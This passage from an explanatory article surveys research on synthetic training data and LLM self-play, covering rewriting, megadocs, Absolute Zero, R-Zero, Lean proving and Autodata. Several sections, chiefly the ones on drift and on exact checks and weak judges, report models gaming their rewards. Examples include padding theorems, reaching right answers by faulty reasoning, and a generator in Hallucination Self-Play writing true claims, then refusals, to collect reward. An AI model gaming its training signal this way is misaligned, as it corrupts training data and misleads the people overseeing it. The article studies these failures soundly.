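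Kang and colleagues (2025), whose earlier work Roberts and colleagues summarise, trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text combined with the output of a 7-billion-parameter generator. They also found that a mixture worked best, with about 30% rewritten text, and that rewritten text alone did worse than human text alone. They didn't count the compute used for rewriting, so the comparable figure above is 33%, which is close. I wouldn't treat 30% as a general rule, though, because the best share in the newer study ranged from zero for Wikipedia to 100% for code problems.

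### When human text runs short

Frontier developers, by contrast, have more computation than text and no stronger model to draw on. Roberts and colleagues simulated these conditions with a fixed stock of 5 billion human-written tokens and student models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each student, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the same stock. A freshly pretrained model doesn't follow instructions, so they fine-tuned the rewriter on 7 million tokens of example rewrites from GLM-5.2, an outside model, and then had it rewrite the stock repeatedly.

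At every model size, training on a mix of human text and rewrites beat the best run on human text alone. The largest compute budget was equal to 24 passes over the human text. With that budget, the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on human text overfitted badly, reaching 1.24 bits per byte at its best point but finishing at 1.51. The best mixture, with 71% rewrites, reached about 1.16. By the compute formula, that run made fewer than five passes over the human text and read about 58 billion tokens of rewrites once each. Gains from repetition usually shrink after about four passes, so the rewrites replaced passes that would have taught the model little.

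In some cases, rewrites may help only by reducing repetition. The law fitted to the 1-billion-parameter runs predicts the same eventual loss with and without rewrites, while the other three fits predict a lower loss with them. Rewrites also helped less on questions that test knowledge. On those questions, the 3-billion-parameter model did best with human text alone until the budget exceeded six passes, and the smallest model did best with human text alone at every budget but one.

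Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, studied a much more severe data shortage and assumed unlimited computation. They looked for the best 300-million-parameter model they could train on 200 million tokens of web text, about 164,000 pages. Careful tuning and many passes over the human text gave a loss of 3.55. They then had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, rewrite every page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Training on both the pages and the rewrites lowered the loss to 3.41.

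They express this gain as data efficiency, meaning how many times more human text the original recipe would need to reach the same loss. Earlier experiments suggested that the loss falls with the amount of human text D as 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89. Subtracting 1.89 from both losses and inverting the formula gives

((3.55 − 1.89) / (3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47,

which agrees with the published 1.48 apart from rounding. The exponent 1/0.23 is more than four, so a 4% fall in loss turns into 48% more data, and any error in the assumed formula grows in the same way.

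The better methods join everything derived from one page into a single long text, a "megadoc". Placing the 32 rewrites end to end, with the original last, raised data efficiency to 1.64. The best method raised it to 1.80 by cutting the page into 33 pieces and inserting reasoning at each cut that leads from the text before it to the text after it. Accuracy on simple science and common-sense questions improved by 5% with plain rewrites and by 9% with the inserted reasoning.

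The benefit of plain rewriting levelled off at around 32 versions per page, while megadocs showed less sign of a plateau. Kim and colleagues attribute most of this difference to longer training, since the megadoc models could take about five times as many steps before they overfitted. When they trained on megadocs with the settings tuned for plain rewrites, an advantage remained but no longer grew with the number of versions. Synthetic mathematical text seems to reach a similar limit at a larger scale. According to Roberts and colleagues, Qin and colleagues (2025) had a 123-billion-parameter model generate mathematical text from web documents, and the benefit levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger student models needed fewer tokens to reach that plateau.

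These methods save human-written text but require a lot of computation. At an average of 708 tokens per rewrite, 32 versions of every page come to about 3.7 billion tokens, which had the same effect as another 96 million human-written tokens. Generating them probably took several times as much computation as training the small student. Under the square-root rule, developers' demand for text doubles every year, so even a data efficiency of 1.80 at frontier scale would cover only about ten months of growth.

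### Whose knowledge the rewrites carry

The generator in the megadocs study had learned from 75,000 times as much text as its student, based on the 15 trillion tokens reported for Llama 3. Some of what it learned may well leak into the rewrites. The best method is also the most exposed to this leakage, because it prompts the generator to supply missing background knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that pretraining a capable generator from scratch would have cost too much.

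They offer several reasons to think that distillation doesn't fully explain the gains. A student five times as large gained more from the same synthetic text, although it was closer to the generator in ability. But a larger student can also absorb more of what a teacher knows, which weakens this evidence. A preliminary 2025 experiment by Kotha and colleagues is more persuasive. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a small set of articles, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and tested it with questions about them. Repeated training on the articles raised its accuracy by up to 3.5%, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rewrites raised it by 16.6%. No stronger model was involved, but Llama had already been trained on a broad range of text, and the task was to learn a few articles, which is very different from pretraining. Rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter Llama didn't help in the same experiment and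 sometimes did harm.

The same-size experiment of Roberts and colleagues is the more direct test, because student and rewriter learned from the same 5 billion tokens. In comparisons judged by other models, the rewriters' versions beat SmolLM2's rewrites of the same pages only 28% to 39% of the time, depending on size, but they still lowered the student's loss. The remaining outside data is the 7 million tokens from GLM-5.2, which seems too little to explain the main result, though it may explain some of it. When the researchers gave one rewriter a fuller course of post-training from SmolLM2's recipe, the students' loss fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average, and 80% of that reduction came from two of the sixteen sources, one of them computer code. Kotha and Percy Liang worked on both this study and the megadocs study, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

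For the data loop, it matters even more whether a better rewriter makes better data, because if it does, each generation of models can improve the next by more. The evidence so far suggests that these gains level off early. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter student on rewrites by a 3-billion-parameter model. With the best mixture at each budget, this closed at most 22% of the gap between students of the two sizes, and in one case it slightly widened the gap. Kotha and colleagues found no significant gain from replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one. Maini and colleagues (2025) found that returns to the rewriter's size flatten near 3 billion parameters. Restating a page is apparently a simple skill, and further intelligence adds little once a model has it. Rewriting therefore looks like a one-time improvement in how much a developer gets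 out of a given text, with little compounding from one model to the next.

### Pretraining with no human text

Rewriting requires existing text, but in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no human text. They start with two small networks with random parameters. One, the generator, writes short computer programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. The programs output sequences of bytes, and the other network, the learner, is trained to predict each next byte. The language has no syntax errors, so even the random programs from an untrained generator run.

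The difficulty is to decide which programs deserve a reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner found hard to predict. A program can satisfy that rule by printing random bytes, which are as hard to predict as anything can be and teach nothing. They settled on a measure of learning progress:

reward = |⟨g, P(θ_past − θ_now)⟩|.

θ_now denotes the learner's current parameters and θ_past its parameters from halfway back through training. The gradient g describes how the loss on a program's output responds to small changes in the parameters, and P rescales each parameter by the step size the training algorithm uses for it. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two directions line up. The reward is high for output that the learner can't yet predict well and that would move its parameters along the same line as its earlier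 progress. A program the learner has mastered gets little reward because it produces almost no gradient, and random bytes get little because their gradient has no particular relation to the path the learner has been following.

In each round, the generator learns to write more of the programs that earned high rewards, and the learner trains on the new output. The system also replays old programs and makes small random changes to successful ones. By round 512, the generator had found programs that print the Fibonacci numbers and the values of quadratic and cubic formulas. Cowsik and colleagues also drew 164 million programs at random, enough for more than 53,000 rounds, and found no such programs.

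They then tested the learner, without further training, on web text, pictures, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code. On each kind of data, the loss fell with the computation C spent on self-play, roughly as

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

Random programs from the same language gave much slower progress, so the gain depends on the choice of programs. The learner could also pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input. The researchers trained it on no natural data, but they used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

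The absolute results are still poor. In a comparison of reward rules using models with a million parameters, the chosen rule led to 5.34 bits per byte on web text. Assigning equal probability to all 256 possible bytes gives 8 bits, and random programs led to 7.75. The large models that Roberts and colleagues trained on actual text reach about 1. Training on human-designed artificial grammars also worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for pictures, music and speech. All the self-play models have fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues name larger models as the most immediate open question.

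Self-play was useful as a warm-up. A model of 24.4 million parameters that started from the self-play learner needed 35% fewer tokens of natural sound recordings to finish training than one that started from random parameters, and 28% fewer tokens of pictures. On text it also stayed ahead throughout training, but its lead had narrowed considerably by the end. These comparisons don't count the computation spent on self-play.

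### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by splitting what a model learns from data into two parts. One is contingent information, such as the village's population in the earlier example. The other is universal structure, the patterns that many sources of data share, such as copying, recursion and hierarchy. An ordinary scaling law has one term for the amount of data, and they replace it with two:

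L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/(D_c)ᵝ + C/(D_u)ᵞ.

D_c is the effective amount of contingent information available to the model, D_u is the effective amount of universal structure, and C is now a constant. During self-play the model gets no new information from the world, so D_c stays fixed and its term adds a constant to the loss that self-play cannot remove. D_u can grow, and if it grows as some power of training time, the last term shrinks as a power law, which is the form of the observed curves.

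Human text supplies both ingredients, so both terms fall as a developer adds more of it. In the long run, the term that falls more slowly determines the rate of improvement. Cowsik and colleagues found that loss fell with self-play at rates broadly similar to those other researchers had measured for training directly on natural data. For web text, the exponent was 0.123, compared with published values between 0.048 and 0.099. They cautiously infer that much of the benefit of extra natural data may come from its universal structure.

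The split is helpful, but this evidence for it is weak. Nobody measured D_c or D_u separately, and the equation can fit almost any power law. The exponents are also inconsistent. Two ways of encoding the same pictures as bytes gave 0.066 and 0.145, and for DNA the self-play exponent was at least seven times the published ones. Even a similar exponent doesn't show what level a curve is approaching, and a model that has never seen English can improve at a respectable rate while remaining useless for writing it.

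Still, the equation helps show what each kind of synthetic data could do. Rewrites help a model get more out of the contingent information it already has, and may expose some extra structure. Self-play increases only D_u, so if the split is roughly right, a developer with enough computation can generate universal structure at any time.

### How far small experiments reach

The largest run in any of these studies used 10²² operations. The run that Villalobos and colleagues expected to exhaust public human text in about 2028 would use five million times as many. Scaling laws are meant for extrapolating to much larger runs, but the rewriting law could be tested on only one extrapolation, by a factor of 33. It did well there, with an error of about 1%, which was small compared with the 7% improvement from rewriting.

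The law was much less reliable for particular skills. Roberts and colleagues also trained models with the mixtures it recommended for question answering, mathematics and code, and the loss was 4%, 14% and 32% higher than forecast, respectively. These tests measure the probability a model gives to a correct answer, not whether it can produce one. Estimates of how much human text the rewrites save are even less reliable. For the 22-billion-parameter model, one fit implies that a developer without rewrites would need five times as many tokens, while another fit to much the same runs implies twelve times as many, with a plausible range from 6 to 45.

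Extrapolations by different groups can also contradict each other. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) projected that paraphrases stop helping once models exceed 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues respond that their 22-billion-parameter model did benefit. But that model had all the human text it needed, whereas the projection concerned a fixed stock of text, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement. The benefit also depends on the quality of the human text. Rewrites helped less when Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered web collection, and they suggest that rewriting improves good source text less. Frontier developers filter their text carefully, so they may get smaller gains than those in these experiments.

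The rewriting experiments also stop after one round of the data loop. A model rewrites the existing text and a student trains on the result, but the student does not then rewrite the text for a successor. Repeating the process over several generations would show whether the gains add up, level off or give way to model collapse. This would take little compute with billion-parameter models, and would be more informative about the loop than another single-round experiment at ten times the size.

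## Experiments in which models set and solve their own tasks

Using a stronger model improves rewriting only a little, but it may help more with setting exercises, because a stronger model can write harder ones and a verifier can check its solutions. Researchers call it self-play when a model trains on exercises it sets itself, although in most work on language models there is no opponent.

In each round of the loop, a proposer model writes a task, such as the earlier exercise about train departures. A solver, usually a second copy of the same model, attempts the task several times, and a verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. Reinforcement learning then updates both models before the next round, rewarding the solver for answers marked right and the proposer for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver.

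The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which trained by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied part of this idea to language models with STaR, a method in which a model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then trained on the reasoning that had led to correct answers.

### Why tasks of middling difficulty teach most

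Reinforcement learning typically compares each attempt with the solver's average on similar attempts. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the solver passes a given task with probability p. The average score is then p, so a pass lies 1 − p above the average and a fail lies p below it. The average squared difference, a rough measure of how strongly the task can change the model, is

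p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the variance of the solver's score peaks at 0.25 when it passes half the time, falls to 0.09 at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and is about 0.01 at 1%.

Some algorithms rescale the differences so that a rare success counts for more, but that doesn't help if every attempt at a task gets the same mark. Eight attempts at a task with a 50% pass rate will include both passes and failures 99% of the time. That falls to 34% for a task with a 5% pass rate and 8% for one with a 1% pass rate. The information measure from the theory section leads to a similar conclusion. If p is the pass rate, each accepted answer carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the average attempt carries p × log₂(1/p), which is highest at a pass rate of about 37%.

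A task can be the right difficulty and still not be worth learning, though. A solver that can only guess at a yes-or-no question will pass half the time, which gives the highest possible variance, but it may learn nothing that helps with other questions.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model without any human-written tasks. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Because the computer works out the answers, the model can't supply a wrong one, as it could in the train exercise. The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

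The main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. One version was specialised in code. Its average rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although the training included no mathematics problems as such. Its overall average was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which used 57,000 of them.

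Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the rise from 6.7% to 20% means the model solved six questions instead of two. The general version of the model finished with an overall average of about 47%, level with the version that Qwen's developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. So ordinary fine-tuning also brings out at least part of the ability that self-play brought out.

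Zhao and colleagues report larger gains for larger models. Their code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. But before this training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower on mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one, so its starting score may have understated its ability and inflated its gain. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.2 points from setting and solving its own tasks, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems.

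R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published later in 2025, also does without a computer to check answers. It treats the solver's most common answer to a question as correct, which makes this a form of sharpening. Absolute Zero gives its proposer a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate, or zero if the solver always passes or always fails. This reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely passes, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. R-Zero's reward, 1 − 2|p − ½|, is highest for tasks that the solver passes half the time, and it includes a penalty for repeated questions.

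In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero and compared it with their own method, R-Few, which adds a small number of human-written examples. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3. General-Reasoner is a conventional system trained on the full set of human-made questions that R-Few samples from.

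| Training method | Human examples | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% sample | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% sample | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero did about as well as Absolute Zero even though nothing outside the model checked R-Zero's answers. The comparison is loose, because Yu, Liang and colleagues took the Absolute Zero scores from another study. Still, it suggests that the early gains from self-play don't depend much on accurate marking. Nearly a third of R-Zero's gain on the smaller model came from one test of grade-school arithmetic problems.

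Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, since the 8-billion-parameter model trained with R-Few overtook General-Reasoner. However, every self-play method in the table raised the smaller model's score by more points. The larger model started from a higher score and had less room to improve, so these results neither confirm nor refute the trend in Absolute Zero. Nobody has yet shown clearly that self-play helps more as models get better.

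### Plateaus, drift and repetitive tasks

R-Zero's proposer soon began to write repetitive questions. Yu, Liang and colleagues measured the questions' variety by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words, and the score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions became very long, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs. When the researchers tested the untrained base model on questions from different stages of training, it got more of the later ones wrong, mostly because the proposer's reward had made the questions longer without making them require deeper reasoning.

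R-Few counters this by showing the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time. The solver trains on both human and synthetic questions, using only those it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The variety and length of the proposer's questions stayed steady, and the solver's score plateaued later and at a higher level. But the solver trained for only 100 steps, too few to tell whether R-Few avoids the plateau or postpones it.

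In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had labelled themselves. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters raised its score from 37.1 to 40.3 in three rounds, and one with 7 billion parameters went from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse. They attribute this to errors in the models' own labels, which accumulate from round to round.

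They also tested how much human examples widen the range of tasks a model proposes. They had several models write 1,000 requests each and scored the results by the effective number of distinct kinds of request. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored highest, at 12.0. A set of 175 human-written requests scored 20.0, and giving a model the whole set as a starting point raised its score to 29.1. Frontier models therefore cover a rather narrow range without examples, but a small amount of human data can widen it considerably.

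The longest test of self-play is in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), by Bailey, Wen and colleagues. They aimed to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and started with three copies of it: a proposer, a solver and a guide. For each problem still unsolved, the proposer writes an easier, related one for the solver to practise on. The guide scores the new problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

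They tested the system with parts removed:

- Without the unsolved problems as a starting point, and with no guide, the proposer wrote plenty of problems at the right difficulty, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the fixed set.
- Without the guide alone, the proposer took to writing theorems with long strings of alternatives joined by "or". More than 80% of its theorems ended up in this form, compared with under 10% of the originals, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length.
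- With a proposer that stayed as it was at the start, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote and ran short of new ones. This still worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and projected that the full system would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems, compared with 65.5% without the guide. That 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which their estimates varied when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The projection for ordinary reinforcement learning was about 7% lower than for the full system. The curves they fitted always level off, so the ceiling is partly an assumption, and a few problems may be impossible because of errors in translating them into Lean. Even so, the most durable self-play system in these studies is projected to leave about a third of the problems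 unsolved.

The loop can also stop when the solver's answers lose variety. When Bailey and colleagues used CISPO, a popular training algorithm, the solver began to give nearly the same answer on every attempt. Most tasks then had a pass rate p of either 0 or 1, so the variance p(1 − p) was zero and the proposer had nothing to learn from. Self-play with CISPO did essentially no better than CISPO alone. The solver's answers stayed varied under an algorithm that trained it only on problems it passed at most half the time.

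The system also needed some human help. The researchers ran a long trial, read the problems it produced and adjusted the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. They expect harder problems to require a guide that learns during training, because the most useful practice problems will change as the solver improves.

### Autodata: tasks from documents, with stronger models involved

A proposer can also get its material from outside the model. The proposer and solver in *Dr. Zero* (2026) use a search engine, which gives them access to facts that neither has learned. In *Autodata* (2026), Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta went further and had an agent design the data, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps using tools and other models. The agent writes a question based on a document, tests it on two solvers, studies what went wrong and tries again.

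In the first experiment, the agent worked through more than 10,000 computer-science papers. For each, it wrote a research question, a reference answer and a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for marking answers). A weak solver, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, and a strong solver, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion, each attempted the question three times. The agent kept a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 65%, the weak solver scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points.

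Ordinary prompting produced questions that hardly distinguished the two models, on which the weak solver averaged 67.7% and the strong one 69.6%. On the questions the agent kept, the weak solver averaged 45.8% and the strong one 77.2%. The agent needed an average of 6.59 rounds to produce each question it kept, and 80% of the failed rounds produced questions that were too easy. It tended to ask for a general summary at first, and later asked about particular steps of an algorithm or the paper's own argument. After a final quality check, about 1,300 questions remained for training.

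Legal questions had the opposite problem of being too hard. On questions that ordinary prompting produced from court opinions, the weak solver averaged 15.9% and often scored zero on every attempt, which left reinforcement learning with little to learn from. Here a model acting as judge decided, without fixed thresholds, whether each question was suitable for training. After about five rounds per question, the weak solver's average rose to 28.3% and its scores varied much more between attempts. The gap between the solvers narrowed from 55.8 to 41.5 points. The agent could therefore correct questions that were too hard as well as ones that were too easy.

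Kulikov and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on either the agent's questions or the same number of ordinary synthetic ones. They held back 100 questions from each of the two computer-science sets for testing. For law, they used an outside benchmark, PRBench, and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

| Model | Easier research questions | Harder research questions | PRBench law | PRBench law, hard subset |
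|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no further training | 0.630 | 0.366 | 0.280 | 0.167 |
| Same model, ordinary synthetic questions | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.253 |
| Same model, the agent's questions | 0.774 | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.315 |
| 397 billion parameters, no further training | – | – | 0.404 | 0.277 |

The legal result is more convincing, because the benchmark and the marker came from outside the system. In the computer-science experiment, Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics and marked the answers in both training and the final tests, so the student may partly have learned to write what Kimi rewards. The harder test's questions also came from the agent's own pipeline. But the student trained on the agent's questions also did better on the easier test, whose questions resembled the other student's training data. The legal experiment has a smaller flaw, which is that the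 judge saw statistics on how models perform on PRBench, and the agent's questions ended up closer in length to the benchmark's.

Gains in science were much smaller. The agent wrote 9,000 problems in mathematics and physics, starting from an existing synthetic collection. Training on them raised the student's average on an outside benchmark from 50.43% to 51.47%. Training on the existing collection raised it to 51.10%, and training on both, with twice as many problems, raised it to 51.17%. Kulikov and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement to shorter reasoning, because the untrained model often ran out of space before it reached an answer.

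The system also improved the agent itself. Kimi K2.6 read records of failed questions, diagnosed the causes and rewrote the agent's instructions, and the system kept a change only if it did better on papers set aside for this purpose. Over 233 attempts, the share of questions that met the criteria rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One change required each question to depend on knowledge specific to the paper. Another removed penalty points from the rubrics, because they had often misfired and lowered the strong solver's scores. The model's parameters didn't change. The share of questions that meet the criteria also doesn't measure how much a student learns from them.

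This is partly distillation. The student trained on its own attempts rather than a teacher's answers, but a much larger model chose what it should practise, wrote the marking criteria and applied them. The survey by Yang and colleagues would still count such a system as self-improvement, since its definition allows outside teachers and verifiers. But the reliance on a larger model matters for a frontier developer, which has no stronger model to use. Kulikov and colleagues note that the strong solver could be the same model as the weak one, given more computing time or information that the weak one lacks. All three of their experiments used the 397-billion-parameter model as the strong solver, so using the same model for both roles still needs to be tested.

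### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all.

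Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model, which has only been pretrained, solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Base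 models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that the base models could have produced those solutions themselves. By contrast, a model distilled from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues published this a month before *Absolute Zero*, and several people worked on both. If they are right, self-play of this kind mostly draws on a limited supply of ability from pretraining. But they studied fairly small open models with modest amounts of training, and left open whether much more training would change the result.

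More recently, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its base if the tasks follow a curriculum. The long Lean run offers more detailed evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the 3,323 problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. With self-play, the model made steady progress on these from the beginning and had solved almost 10% of them after 8 million attempts. Self-play also beat repeatedly sampling answers from the starting model, which is in effect a pass@k test with a very large k. This is good evidence that practice on easier related problems can enable a model to solve harder ones.

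The evidence has limits. Bailey and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any version of the model solved it at any point, and they counted only the problems the model was training on. They report that their 7-billion-parameter model overtook a version with 671 billion parameters, but by then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and the larger one had made four.

The science experiment with Autodata fits the older view better. On the outside benchmark, training on the agent's problems raised the student's average score by 1.04 points but its pass@8 by only 0.37, and ordinary synthetic problems raised pass@8 slightly more. However, eight attempts are too few to show the limits of a model's ability. Short training on a fixed set of problems seems mainly to improve reliability, while longer training with new intermediate tasks can probably add some ability. The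 best evidence that longer training can do this comes from formal proof, where checking is exact and takes little compute.

Greater reliability can still be very valuable. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of 20-step jobs. If its accuracy rises to 98% per step, it will finish about two-thirds. Jobs that were once too hard to train on then produce a mixture of successes and failures, so the model can learn from them. A high pass@256 is also of little practical use unless something can pick out a correct answer from the 256 attempts.

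### Exact checks and weak judges

According to Yu, Mou and colleagues, most self-play research deals with tasks that a machine can check, such as code and mathematics. Even for these tasks, an exact verifier checks only part of what matters. Lean, for example, can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. In Bailey's experiments, the proposer could still earn rewards with ugly, useless theorems, even though the solver could not get credit for a false proof.

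Mathematics problems that ask for a number are a little easier to exploit than programming problems, because the verifier usually compares only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard competition problems that the models rarely solved. Their trained model had answered six of these problems correctly, but on two of the six, none of its correct answers rested on valid reasoning. Training on final answers can therefore reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A program has to pass all of its tests, which is much harder to do by luck, though weak tests give less protection.

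Judging essays, advice or research ideas takes a person or another model, and models are easily misled. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might make a worse answer look better. Without a rubric, the models preferred the right answer 36% to 54% of the time, no better than guessing. With a r, accuracy rose to between 64% and 84%. The examples were deliberately difficult, and models may well judge everyday answers better. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever a judge overrates, so even if the judge is wrong only one time in five, a model in training is likely to produce more and more of the difficult cases.

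Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Hallucination Self-Play*. They wanted to train a model to detect hallucinations, meaning claims that a source document doesn't support. A generator, which started from the same base model, was meant to write false claims for the detector to practise on. It earned more reward the less often the detector caught them, provided the detector caught them at least once. The generator found that it could earn this reward by writing true claims, which the detector rightly failed to flag. These true claims then entered the training data labelled "hallucination".

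Yang, Liang and colleagues then required that each claim either leave out the known correct answer or mention a name that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator switched to empty replies and refusals, which also leave out the correct answer. The researchers penalized these, detecting them with a list of typical refusal phrases and another check by the base model. Anyone who read the output could see both exploits, and the fixes relied on questions with known answers. A developer who applies self-play to open-ended work may have no such answers, and a stronger model's exploits could be much harder to notice.

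## What developers report about making their own data

Developers already use such methods to train the models they release. The most detailed public accounts are the technical reports on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The figures in these reports are self-reported, and each developer decides what to count. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, cites the reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and two other models as evidence that synthetic rather than real-world data now forms the core of reinforcement learning for agents.

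### How much of the data comes from models

In pretraining, synthetic text is usually one of several data sources. The South Korean company SKT trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic data alongside web text, code and books. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its researchers had a model rewrite factual documents in varied styles and turn mathematical ones into study notes, but they used at most two rewrites of each factual collection (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Greco, Mulepati and colleagues at the chip-maker NVIDIA report in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) that rewritten and augmented web text usually contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens. In a corpus of 45 trillion tokens, that could be from about 0.1% to several percent.

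DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a recent model on a corpus of that size. Its researchers report in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that they filtered out model output that added little information, including text from weaker models and poor machine translations. They regard such text as a hidden form of duplication that may do harm over a long training run. They also avoided large-scale synthesis of data that combines pictures and text, because they thought the raw web already supplied plenty. However, they describe their experiments with models that help revise the data as groundwork for producing synthetic text on a large scale later.

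Models make a much larger share of the data for later stages, where developers teach a model to use tools and finish long jobs. The most useful unit here is the trajectory, the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including each action and its result. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from a different developer than Kimi K2. For all the training after the main pretraining run, the team gathered 106 million documents and trajectories, totaling 1.17 trillion tokens, or about 11,000 per item. Three-quarters of the trajectories came from the team's own pipelines and the rest from public datasets. The token total includes documents, so it doesn't show how much of the text was purely model-made.

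Environments are harder to count. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese open model, describes using models to turn real software tasks into thousands of environments in which an agent works through a command line. DeepSeek instead counts sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which agents make their attempts. Training V4.1-Flash required millions at once, whereas Moonshot's system for Kimi K2 supported just over 10,000 about a year earlier. The sandbox figures come from two companies and measure attempts in progress rather than distinct tasks, but they suggest that this kind of training has grown very quickly.

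Developers often use other companies' models to make the data. The K2-Horizon team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write tasks and produce trajectories for fine-tuning, and SKT used stronger open models alongside its own. Training on such data is partly distillation, so it is weak evidence about whether the strongest model can improve its successor. The K2-Horizon team argues that a teacher model's limits need not limit the data it helps to make, which is plausible where the source material contains information the teacher lacks. The team's main source is a collection of GitHub pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to real software. It also used 1.3 million office files from the same projects for tasks in document work.

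### One pipeline from start to finish

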